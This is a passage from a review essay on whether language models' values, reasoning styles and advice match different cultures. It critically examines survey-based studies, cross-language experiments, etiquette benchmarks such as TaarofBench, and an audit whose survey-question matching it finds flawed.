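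This result and the improvement Tao and colleagues found with cultural prompting can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Tao and colleagues averaged answers over ten wordings and reduced them to two coordinates, which cancels much of the error on single questions. Khan and colleagues counted the error on every question. Cultural prompting may move a model towards the right region of the map while many of its individual answers remain wrong.

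Comparisons between countries are also more reliable than the evidence of unstable answers suggests. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and changed the sample answers in their prompts, each model's alignment scores across countries correlated at 0.966 to 0.998 with its original scores. A model's answers can evidently change a good deal while the ranking of countries by alignment stays almost the same, though the several sample answers in the prompts may have made the models more stable. Similarly, when Wightman and colleagues accounted for variation in each model's replies, the overall scores were unstable but the differences between countries and social groups remained.

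### Multiple choice and free answers

Users typically describe a situation to a chatbot and get several paragraphs back. Few ask it to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. The format can change a model's answers. Using a political questionnaire, Paul Röttger and others (cited by Rystrøm and colleagues) found that models gave different answers when they could write freely than when they had to pick an option.

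In an earlier study, researchers forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair. The model may still have a leaning, since developers may have trained it to give the neutral answer whenever one is available. Reporting either result alone would be misleading, and Khan and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their methods in advance, as many psychologists now do.

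Letting models answer freely creates a different problem, because they can decline. In the Ghent study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave no valid answer in 21% of cases. The researchers dropped eight questions because at least one model never answered them, and most of the eight were controversial or concerned particular institutions. The remaining questions may therefore miss some of the sharpest disagreements between a model and its users.

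The imagined surveys that Rystrøm and colleagues used are closer to ordinary writing, but they measure what a model attributes to other people, which may differ from what it would recommend. People's survey answers predict some of their behavior, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models. Separate tests are therefore needed to find out whether a model's advice favors the same values as its survey answers.

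### Is the Western lean real?

Defenders of the surveys can reply that the same lean appears despite these differences in method, whereas pure noise would favour different countries from one study to the next. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, found that earlier English-language models captured the moral norms of rich Western countries more accurately than those of other countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) questioned a model in several languages and found that its answers best matched those of WEIRD countries. Other researchers found related patterns using the cultural map, distributions of opinion, data on individual Europeans and estimates of other people's morals.

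That is a good argument against the title *Randomness, Not Representation*, but Khan and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they write that their results do not show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid". Still, the studies are only partly independent of one another. Many use the World Values Survey, as do newer tests such as *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), which covers GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models have probably seen that survey's questions and published results in training. Most of the studies also depend on English prompts or fixed answer options, so they could share an error that more studies of the same kind wouldn't reveal.

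The findings also differ on whose values the models resemble. GPT-4o's answers were close to Finland's, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher with Chile and Mongolia than with most Western countries, and none of six models favoured the United States in Portuguese. The pattern is only loosely "Western", and calling it "American" would often be wrong.

Model answers still most plausibly lean broadly towards the values of rich Western countries, because this pattern appears with different human data and Liu and colleagues found that the order of countries stayed stable when they changed the prompt. The evidence is much weaker for exact distances, for small differences between neighbouring countries, and for claims that one model is better aligned than another when the higher-scoring model may simply give answers near the midpoint.

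The Ghent results suggest that the lean may come partly from models' answers about gender and gay rights. Wightman and colleagues point out that models tend to support equality on these questions, which would put them closer to secular and liberal respondents in any country. A secular graduate in Sofia may therefore agree with a model's answers more than a devout pensioner in Stockholm does. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria hardly shrank when the researchers adjusted for education, religion and the other social differences they had measured.

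## Do models reason in the style of one culture?

Two models could favour the same values but reason differently, one by sorting a problem into categories and the other by tracing how the people in it are connected. Researchers have looked for these styles by giving models tests that psychologists use on people, such as choosing which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog go together. Two teams that did this in 2023 reached opposite conclusions about OpenAI's GPT models.

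### Similar tasks, opposite verdicts

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, concluded that GPT thinks like people in WEIRD societies. Most of their evidence concerns values. They asked GPT questions from the World Values Survey, each 1,000 times, and measured how closely its answers matched those of people in each country. The match was weaker for countries culturally further from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries. This figure comes entirely from survey answers on matters such as religion, trust and politics, although the paper's abstract links it to "cognitive psychological tasks".

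One study tested reasoning style with 20 sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". Pairing hair with beard counts as analytic, and pairing hair with shampoo counts as holistic. Across 1,100 runs, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland, out of 31 populations compared.

Atari and colleagues also asked GPT how an average person might complete sentences beginning "I am". It mostly listed personal characteristics, whereas people in less WEIRD societies tend to mention family and social roles. This suggests that GPT's picture of an average person is Western, but it isn't evidence that GPT reasons in a Western way.

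In *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a similar task with ten scored sets of words. GPT-3.5 chose the holistic pair, such as a train with its tracks, 87% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 85% of the time. Both shares were above the average for most of the Chinese provinces where earlier researchers had used the task.

Jin and colleagues also had the models rate statements about attention, causes, change and contradiction from 1 (analytic) to 7 (holistic). GPT-4 averaged 5.01, compared with 4.87 in an earlier sample of 702 people. The difference is statistically significant but less than a third of the standard deviation of the human scores. The researchers ran each condition only ten times, but the runs varied so little that even a trivial gap could be significant.

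On a questionnaire about the self, GPT-3.5 scored far above the human average for both independence (6.98 against 4.73) and interdependence (5.85 against 4.81). A respondent who agreed with almost every statement would get similar scores, so these may reflect a tendency to agree more than any view of the self.

The two teams used different sets of words and compared the models with different groups of people, and either difference could have affected their conclusions. A language model may also pair "train" with "tracks" because the words often occur in the same sentence, which has nothing to do with East Asian culture. Ten or twenty sets of words are too few to show that a model reasons in a Western or Eastern style.

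### A change of language

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Luyang Song and Lu Doris Zhang asked whether the same model changes its style with the language of the prompt. They predicted that models would be more interdependent and holistic in Chinese than in English. They tested GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. For each measure, they collected 100 responses in each language, resetting the model every time.

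Four of the measures concerned the self and the group. On three questionnaires, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*. On the fourth, they chose between pairs of circles to represent a person's relationship with relatives, friends or colleagues, with more overlap meaning more interdependence. Both models gave more interdependent answers in Chinese.

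The other three measures concerned reasoning (Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*). In one, the models read short stories about people's behaviour and rated how far personality or circumstances had caused it. In Chinese, they gave more weight to circumstances. In another, they estimated the chances of future events, such as two fighting kindergartners becoming lovers as adults, and gave higher estimates in Chinese.

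The remaining task tested whether the models judged arguments by logic or by intuition. An example is the argument that all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and therefore cigarettes are healthy. The conclusion follows from the premises but is obviously false. The models were more likely to reject such arguments in Chinese than in English. In Chinese, they also more often wrote that the answer depended on the situation, or gave a range of scores instead of a single one.

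Zhang and Lu described the effects to Dolan as "medium to large by behavioral science standards". The usual standard is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*.

By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Among people, the standard deviation *s* reflects how much individuals differ. In a test of one model, it reflects how much the model's answers vary from run to run, which may be very little. For example, Hu and colleagues had models rate how often they would ideally feel calm. The average was 4.93 out of 5 in English and 4.72 in Chinese. The gap of 0.21 points counts as a large effect (*d* = 0.92) because the answers hardly varied, but few users would notice it. A "medium to large" effect in a model may therefore be a much smaller difference than the same label suggests for people.

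Lu and colleagues also asked GPT for help choosing between two insurance slogans, "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance" and "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance". It favoured the first when asked in English and leaned towards the second when asked in Chinese. This test is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire. Someone who asks in Chinese probably wants to sell insurance to Chinese speakers, so the change may be a sensible guess about the audience rather than a fault.

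Language would be a less reliable guide to the culture of an English speaker in Singapore. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang worries that people in collectivist countries who use AI in English may absorb individualistic values without knowing it. The study did not include such users.

Finally, the researchers kept the prompts in English but added "You are an average person born and living in China." The answers became more interdependent and holistic, much like those the models gave in Chinese. The added sentence may have evoked a stereotype, and the resemblance to the models' Chinese answers doesn't show that Chinese people would answer this way.

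Other researchers have found English-like representations inside models. This doesn't rule out an effect of language, because a model can rely on these representations and still answer differently in Chinese than in English.

### Eight models and new questions

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that Lu and colleagues had tested only two models, with 4 to 12 items per task, and had not released their materials. Sun and Wang designed four new experiments with 30 to 60 items each and ran them in both languages on four American models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B).

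Averaged over the eight models, prompt language had no significant effect in any of the four experiments. Some models shifted, but in different directions. When the models explained people's conduct, Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale, while GPT's and ERNIE's were about 0.18 points lower. When they predicted how relationships would develop, GPT's ratings were 0.23 points higher in Chinese, while Kimi's were 0.30 points lower. In a small extra test with the overlapping circles, only ERNIE answered differently in the two languages.

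These results are evidence against a general rule that Chinese prompts make models reason holistically. They are weaker evidence that Lu and colleagues were wrong about the models they tested, because several features of the replication could have hidden an effect.

The most serious problem is in the task about explaining behavior, where Sun and Wang told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so their account also predicts little difference between the languages here. The models rated four statements about personal traits or outside pressures for each story, but Sun and Wang report a single average for each model. Unless they reversed the ratings for one kind of statement, a shift from personal to outside causes would cancel out in that average.

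A sample prompt also told models not to assume anything about cultural background, and to choose the neutral midpoint if a scenario lacked detail. Such instructions may make answers more consistent, but they suppress the assumptions the experiment was meant to detect.

Sun and Wang replaced the three questionnaires about the group with scenarios, such as two people in conflict, and asked how likely their relationship was to improve. These scenarios are closer to the original task about expecting change than to the questionnaire statements about respecting group decisions, so the questionnaire results remain largely untested. Switching language changed the average answer by only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding a sentence about people's capacity to grow and change raised it by 0.165. The lack of a language effect therefore can't be explained by models giving the same answer regardless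 of the prompt.

The logic task is harder to interpret. The main paper describes it as judging whether a conclusion is intuitively acceptable, but the supplement describes it as judging whether the conclusion logically follows. The original task depended on the conflict between these two questions. The models also scored only 40% on one kind of item and 34% on the other, below the 50% or so expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. There may be a problem with the items or the scoring.

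Sun and Wang's choice of *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, probably matters less. They set it to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so small changes in its leanings may not show. But they report that Lu and colleagues also used zero. If so, temperature can't explain why the results differ, and the original study is weaker too, because 100 nearly identical responses to a question are hardly more informative than one.

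They also required the models to give reasons, hoping this would make the answers more deliberate. In the sample output, however, the score comes before the reason. A model writes its answer in order, so the written reason could not have influenced the score, although the instruction to give one might have.

The editors of *Nature Human Behaviour* rejected the critique, judging that it did not fundamentally challenge the original conclusions. The dispute is still open because Sun and Wang could not use the original items and tested newer versions of both models. The original effect might depend on a few questions, or it might be real in the older models and have faded since. Running the original items on both old and new models would help decide between these explanations.

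### Matches, reversals and cancellations

Hu and colleagues varied the model's origin as well as the prompt language. They compared OpenAI's models (GPT-4o for text and DALL-E 3 for drawings) with Baidu's (ERNIE 4.5 for text and iRAG-1.0 for drawings). They ran eight tasks 100 times each for every combination of origin and language, at a temperature of 1. Four of the tasks concerned reasoning and attention.

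| Measure and human pattern (Hu and colleagues) | Chinese / American model | Chinese / English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra objects in a drawn landscape (East Asians add more) | 8.1 / 11.5, reversed | 10.7 / 8.9, matches |
| Height of the horizon in pixels (East Asians draw it higher) | 520 / 533, reversed | 523 / 530, no clear difference |
| Background objects in a description (East Asians mention more) | 12.3 / 8.7, matches | 10.1 / 10.9, reversed |
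| Individual causes of a colleague's lateness (North Americans favour them more) | 4.75 / 4.67, reversed | 4.68 / 4.74, matches |
| Collective causes of the lateness (East Asians favour them more) | 3.17 / 2.81, matches | 3.05 / 2.93, matches |
| Pairing by relation, such as seagull and sky (East Asians do so more) | 6.0 / 8.1, reversed | 7.1 / 7.0, no clear difference |

Differences by model origin match the human pattern on two of the six measures and reverse it on the other four. Differences by prompt language match it on three and reverse it on one. Hu and colleagues reasonably conclude that neither origin nor language consistently explains the models' behaviour. Still, prompt language shifted the explanations of lateness in the direction that Lu and colleagues had found, though only by about a tenth of a point.

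The result for pairing words also combines two large, opposite shifts. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, so it was *less* holistic in Chinese. GPT-4o's scores, inferred from the averages for both models together, were about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English, as the human pattern would predict. Because the shifts nearly cancel, the combined average wrongly suggests that language made no difference. Averages over the eight models in Sun and Wang's experiments could mislead in the same way.

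The other four tasks tested which emotions the models favour. Studies of people suggest that Americans value excitement more than East Asians do, and calm less. Drawings of success followed this pattern. The Chinese generator produced 41 images with calm scenes, and the American one produced 2.

The written answers did not follow this pattern. ERNIE gave higher ratings than GPT-4o for how often it would like to feel excited and how often it would like to feel calm. English prompts also raised both ratings. When ERNIE answered in English, it gave calm feelings the maximum rating of 5 in all 100 runs.

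Hu and colleagues attribute this uniformly positive tone to preference tuning, which they think gives models the manner of a cheerful assistant and hides any cultural tendencies learned in pretraining. They did not test the models before preference tuning, so this remains a hypothesis. The rating scale may also be part of the problem, because a model that already answers 5 for one feeling can't rate another higher. GPT-3.5's high scores for both kinds of self are hard to interpret for the same reason.

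The study has other limitations. The researchers used only one wording per task, and other AI models scored the drawings and free text without a human check. The study also covered only one company from each country, so a difference between GPT-4o and ERNIE could come from their size or tuning rather than their country of origin.

Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about origin in *AI models as cultural beings*, though the same limit applies to their study. They compared two versions each of ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot using established psychological scales and found that the models' values and thinking largely reflected the culture of their training data.

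### Word order and wrong answers

Differences in grammar between languages can look like differences in thinking. In *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, Sabir, Gasper and colleagues (2025) had models describe photographs in English or Japanese. GPT-4o then judged whether each caption began with the background, which the researchers counted as holistic, or with the main object. The test is based on the finding that Japanese people tend to start with the setting when they describe an underwater scene.

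GPT-4o wrote holistic captions for 5,000 ordinary photographs 20% of the time in English and 29% of the time in Japanese. For about 1,000 photographs of Japan, the shares were 58% and 73%. The content of the photographs therefore made more difference than the language. Sabir and colleagues interpret the results as signs that the model absorbed cultural behaviour from its training data.

Their own translation test suggests a simpler explanation, which is that word order affects whether a caption counts as holistic. Of the captions people wrote in English, 12% were holistic. Machine translation into Japanese raised the share to 28%, about the same as for existing Japanese captions of the same photographs. Translating the Japanese captions into English lowered their share from 27% to 16%. Translation changes the order of the words, so it can shift these shares without any change in what the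 caption writers noticed.

The results also depend on who rates the captions. Three native Japanese speakers rated 200 captions and judged 18% of GPT-4o's Japanese captions holistic, while GPT-4o had judged 29% of them holistic. The objection about word order applies less to the original human study, because that study also counted background details and tested memory.

Errors can also be mistaken for a cultural style. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) gave three questions to 169 people and three models in English, Hebrew and Russian. In one question, an airline agent must make sure everyone flying abroad shows a passport. The agent needs to check the passenger flying to London and the one showing only an identity card. People often check the passenger who already has a passport, although that check can't reveal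 a violation.

ChatGPT-4o answered correctly about 85% of the time in English and 88% in Hebrew, but only 45% in Russian. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right at least 94% of the time in all three languages. But ChatGPT did better in Russian than in English when asked whether R or its equivalent is more common as the first or the third letter of a word. It was right 94% of the time in Russian and 59% in English. The researchers repeated each question 53 to 58 times per language, so these percentages measure how consistently a model handled one puzzle and are only weak evidence about its logic in general.

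These questions have right answers, so they measure accuracy and bias, not cultural style. They matter here because the cigarette argument also has a right answer. Lu and colleagues counted rejecting it as intuitive reasoning, but a model that is worse at logic in Chinese would also reject more valid arguments. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by including arguments about invented objects, where intuition doesn't help. If switching to Chinese added as many mistakes on those arguments as on ones like the cigarette argument, weaker logic would be the better explanation.

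### What do human tests measure in a model?

Sun and Wang argue that a questionnaire about collectivism assumes the respondent has a self, which a model doesn't have. Lu and colleagues can accept much of this, since they claim only that models reproduce cultural patterns in their training text. That narrower claim is enough for studying cultural misalignment, because users react to the answers they read, whether or not anything like thought produced them.

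Tests of holistic thinking are useful here only if they predict the answers that users get. Even among people, a score on one measure of holistic thinking poorly predicts the same person's score on another. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the American models were more holistic than the Chinese ones when pairing words and drawing landscapes, but less holistic when describing scenes. We therefore can't predict from a score on one task whether a chatbot will mention the younger siblings when an eldest child asks about a job abroad.

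Models' familiarity with the tests is another problem, as it is with the World Values Survey. A model might repeat what it has read about how Americans and East Asians answer the classic tests. Grander and colleagues reworded their puzzles and told the models not to use any knowledge of well-known puzzles, but a model may be unable to follow that instruction.

A better test would use requests that people actually make. Native speakers of each language could write several hundred about families, work and quarrels, rather than translating them from the other language. Researchers would give each request to many models in several wordings, with and without naming the user's country. People in each society would answer the same requests, so that researchers could compare the shifts in the models' answers with the differences between people's answers.

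Judges from both societies could then read each answer without knowing who or what wrote it, and record how many people and circumstances it considers, whether it explains behavior by character or situation, and whether it looks for a compromise. Translating the answers in both directions, as Sabir and colleagues did with captions, would show how much of the difference comes from grammar.

Hu and colleagues also propose that researchers use the probabilities a model gives to words to measure which ideas it associates, or change its internal representations and see whether its answers change. These methods could detect tendencies that preference tuning has hidden, and would help explain how a reasoning style arises. They could not replace tests of finished answers, because a tendency affects users only if it appears in an answer.

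None of these studies shows that a difference in reasoning style made a user dissatisfied. Tan and colleagues come closest to testing an effect on users, with an experiment in which people produced more useful but no more original solutions to local creative tasks when their own culture matched the AI model's. Matching did not help with global tasks. The researchers attribute the benefit to a stronger sense of "flow", or absorption in the work, and found similar results in a field study using reports from supervisors and their subordinates. But a matched model may also provide better information about local life. The advantage appeared only on local tasks, which fits that explanation at least as well as a shared way of reasoning.

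## Do the advice and manners of models fit local norms?

People who ask a chatbot how to turn down a host, or whether to leave a marriage, may act on the reply. Survey answers and word-pairing tasks are poor guides to whether that reply suits the people around them, so several teams have tested etiquette and advice directly. Etiquette is easier to test because people who share a custom usually agree on whether someone has followed it.

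### Taarof and ritual refusal

Taarof is a system of ritual politeness in Iran. People make offers that they expect others to refuse, refuse things they mean to accept, and play down compliments. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver who says, "Be my guest this time," at the end of a trip. A foreign passenger might thank him and get out, but an Iranian passenger would recognize the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying.

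Taarof sometimes calls for accepting, so refusing everything would be wrong too. If a boss gets up to pour coffee and offers some to an employee, the employee should decline at first. But if an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, the executive should accept, because a refusal could seem disrespectful. The right reply depends on the setting, the two people's roles and what one of them has just said.

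TaarofBench tests models with 450 short role-plays. Each gives the model a setting, two roles and the other person's opening line, and the model has to reply. Taarof is expected in about 70% of the scenes and would be out of place in the rest. The researchers based the expected behaviour on academic and cultural references, and five native speakers reviewed it. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply met the expectation, and its judgments matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

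| Share of replies that met the expectation (Gohari Sadr and colleagues) | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |
| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Five models, in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

In English, the models did no better than people who don't know the custom. A model that accepted every offer would also do well in the right-hand column, so the models' high scores there aren't evidence of good judgment. The human figures are rough because each group had only 11 people, who answered 30 scenes each. Even native speakers failed to give the expected reply almost a fifth of the time, so a perfect score is not a sensible target.

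Models did much better with Persian prompts in scenes where taarof was expected. DeepSeek V3 rose from 37% to 69%, GPT-4o gained 33 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25. The smaller Llama 3 gained 13, and Dorna, a version of Llama trained further on Persian text, gained only 11. The larger models evidently contained more information about taarof than their English replies suggested. These scenes alone can't rule out that they also refused offers more often in Persian regardless of the situation.

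A reply can be polite by general standards and still break local norms. A standard politeness classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% met expectations where taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness, was called for. In one scene, an opponent compliments a footballer on his winning goal. Replying as the footballer, Llama thanked the opponent and added that the footballer's team deserved the victory, when he should have played down his own part.

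Some replies were correct but rested on wrong reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude met the expectation 13 to 14 points more often when the other person was a woman. In a restaurant scene where a woman offers to pay, GPT-4o correctly insisted on paying, but explained that men customarily cover the meal. The scene did not specify that its character was a man, and the custom applies to both sexes.

Preference tuning on examples of good and bad replies raised Llama 3's score from 37% to 79% on new scenes that called for taarof. Its score also rose from 63% to 70% on scenes that did not, so the model had not simply learned to refuse every time.

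All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The role-play format also limits what the scores mean for ordinary use, since users don't offer hospitality to a chatbot. The scores matter most when a user wants help wording a message to an Iranian host or colleague. Each scene ends after one reply, whereas real taarof can go back and forth several times.

### Taboos in ordinary requests

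Users often don't know that a local custom applies, so they can't ask about it. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice without being asked. It used 1,000 everyday requests written for ten countries, each with a cultural problem among its minor details. A user in France might plan to give chrysanthemums as a thank-you present, although they signify death there. A user in Türkiye might mention throwing away bread, which people there consider disrespectful.

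For each country, two native speakers helped select 20 sensitivities about gifts, food, mourning, public conduct, forms of address and the law. Each sensitivity appeared in five requests. The researchers counted how many of a model's relevant replies explicitly recognized the problem.

Among ten leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the most problems (76%), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 (73%). GPT-5.4 recognized 64%, Grok 4.20 25% and Llama 4 Maverick 12%. The average across the ten models was highest for the United States (70%) and South Korea (60%), and lowest for Türkiye (39%) and India (38%).

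The models often failed to use knowledge they had. On average, they recognized 83% of the sensitivities when the researchers asked about them in short, direct queries, but only 50% when the same sensitivities were details in a larger task. Every model did worse on the larger tasks. This supports the distinction Dev and colleagues draw between a model's knowledge and its behavior. A developer who tests only direct questions about customs would greatly overestimate how often users get a warning.

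Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, such as France's CroissantLLM. Most recognized fewer than 15% of the problems, and several recognized none. Many of these models are small, which probably explains part of the result, but several large ones also did poorly.

The scoring method rewards warnings. Every request contains a real problem, so a model that warned users about everything would not be penalized. A model that suggested roses instead of chrysanthemums without explaining why might get no credit. The comparison between countries is also uncertain, because each country has its own 20 sensitivities and India's may be harder to spot than America's.

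Language had a less consistent effect here than in the taarof test. English prompts improved recognition in the countries with non-European languages and reduced it in the countries with European languages. The results may differ because the two tests require different things of a model. Persian wording can prompt a Persian manner of speaking, but a model must recall a fact to warn someone about a taboo, and it may have learned that fact mostly from English text.

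### Claude's tone in different languages

Role-plays and invented requests can't show how a model treats its real users. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations about subjective matters with three Claude models, in the 20 languages people use most on the company's website. A Claude model labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each reply expressed. The researchers reduced these labels to four scales and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

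Claude's responses differed most between languages in how warm or rigorous they were. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language, joked more and praised people's ideas more often. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English, and it admitted its own errors most readily in Dutch.

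Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and may come away with different impressions of how good it is. If Hindi speakers expect encouragement along with criticism, and can still recognize the criticism, Claude has adapted well. But if they hear less criticism, the Russian speaker gets more useful advice.

We can't tell from the study which is happening, because it includes no data on what speakers of either language wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable or which features of the training data cause it. Claude's candour in Dutch doesn't necessarily reflect the directness the Dutch are known for, because admitting one's own mistakes is different from bluntly pointing out someone else's.

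The differences also explain little about any single reply, since the four scales together capture about 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. As The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and was one of the three models studied. If it rates a Hindi sentence as warmer than an exact Russian translation, some of the difference comes from the labelling. Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not fully rule it out.

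### Advice about family and work

The audit by Jeripity Venkata compares models' advice with what people in each country say they value. It uses ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" One is about an eldest child's job abroad. Others involve a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career, someone whose family is arranging a marriage without love, and an employee who is sure the manager has made a harmful mistake.

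The users supposedly came from ten countries, and the prompts combined language and stated country in four ways:

1. English, with no country stated.
2. The country's own language, with no country stated.
3. The country's own language, with a sentence such as "I am from India."
4. English, with the same sentence.

The first version served as the American baseline, and the remaining three were used for each of the other nine countries. The ten dilemmas made 280 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered all of them, for a total of 840 answers.

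Two other AI models rated every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and subtracted a value from the World Values Survey, rescaled to run from 1 to 5:

gap = average rating − survey value.

A positive gap means that the advice was more individualist than the survey value. In the paper's example, the wife's dilemma for an Indian user, the advice has a rating of 3.9 and the survey value is 2.08, so the gap is +1.82. But 2.08 is India's average over five survey questions. In the paper's own table, India's value on the question matched to this dilemma is 1.00, which would make the gap +2.90.

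Across all 840 answers, the average gap was +0.76. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) leaned further towards individualism than Gemini (+0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap of any country, at +1.85. Japan had the only negative gap, at −0.43, and Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. The dilemma about the wife's career had the largest gap of any dilemma (+1.85). Only the advice on challenging a manager clearly leaned away from individualism (−0.26).

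Separating the ratings from the survey values shows where the differences between countries come from.

| Country (calculated from Jeripity Venkata's tables; small differences are due to rounding) | Average rating of the advice | Average survey value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
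| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Nigerian and Japanese users got advice with similar ratings, so nearly all of the difference between the largest positive gap and the only negative one comes from the survey values. India's gap is smaller than those of Russia, China and Brazil, although the paper describes it as one of the two largest. Indian users got the least individualist advice of all.

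### What did the audit compare the advice with?

The gaps are only as accurate as the survey values, and the audit misdescribes what most of those values measure. The wording of each question is in the questionnaire for this wave of the World Values Survey.

| Dilemmas | What the audit says the question measures | What the survey asked |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' choice of degree; manager; doctor | Deference to authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government |
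| Wife's career | Gender roles (Q75) | Confidence in universities |
| Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage | Attitudes to divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Eldest child; reporting a relative | Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Therapy; religious event | Religion (Q6) | How important religion is in one's life |

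Only the question about religion matches its description. Mistyped question numbers could explain the mismatch if the underlying data were correct, but the values also look wrong for the audit's labels. Under those labels, Germans would be more traditional about gender than Nigerians, and Americans would be less accepting of divorce than Indians. The values are less surprising as measures of confidence in universities and respect for authority.

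The result about managers therefore comes from subtracting people's distrust of their government from scores for advice about their boss. Mexico has the highest possible value on the question about government and China the lowest. The figure given for Japan's acceptance of divorce actually measures its respondents' lack of enthusiasm for greater respect for authority.

The rescaling is a separate problem. Jeripity Venkata says that 1 and 5 correspond to the lowest and highest answers the survey allows. India's value of 1.00 for universities would then mean that practically every Indian respondent had a great deal of confidence in them. China's figure can be checked against IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a data catalogue that lists the number of people who gave each answer. The unweighted average is 1.806 on a scale from 1 to 4, so the stated method gives

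1 + 4 × (1.806 − 1) / 3 = 2.07.

The audit's table lists 1.59. A more likely explanation for the table is that 1 and 5 stand for the lowest and highest countries in some larger group. If so, the audit subtracts a country's relative position from an AI model's rating of a text, and there is no reason a 4 on one scale should equal a 4 on the other.

This could change the sign of a gap as well as its size. Japan has a value of 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, so even the most individualist advice could not have produced a positive gap on those four. If Japan's average survey value were 3.5 instead of 4.11, its overall gap would be positive. The audit therefore doesn't establish that models stereotype the Japanese, or that their advice is 0.76 points too individualist for the world's users.

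The ratings also have weaknesses. The two AI judges' scores correlated at 0.575, so they shared only about a third of their variation, and nobody compared them with scores from human raters in the ten countries. The judges were also given the user's country, which might have affected their ratings, but one comparison suggests that any effect was small. The English prompts that didn't state a country were identical for Nigeria and the United States, and the answers averaged 4.17 and 4.23 respectively.

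Some of the findings don't depend on the survey. Adding the survey values back gives average ratings of about 4.3 for advice on the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.1 for challenging a manager. The models seem to encourage people to put themselves first more in marriage than at work. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned caution about managers from human resources guides and similar professional text.

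Comparisons within a country are also valid, because the same survey value applies to both sides. When the prompt was in the country's own language, adding "I am from..." lowered the average rating from 3.94 to 3.74. With the country stated in both cases, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. These two differences are hard to interpret because they are small, neither is statistically significant after a correction for testing three models, and the translations came from Google Translate.

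A sounder audit would pair each dilemma with a survey question on the same subject. It could pair the eldest child's dilemma with the World Values Survey question on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) avoids the matching problem by starting from 55 survey questions and putting each to Claude both directly and as a request for advice.

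### Therapy and brain scans

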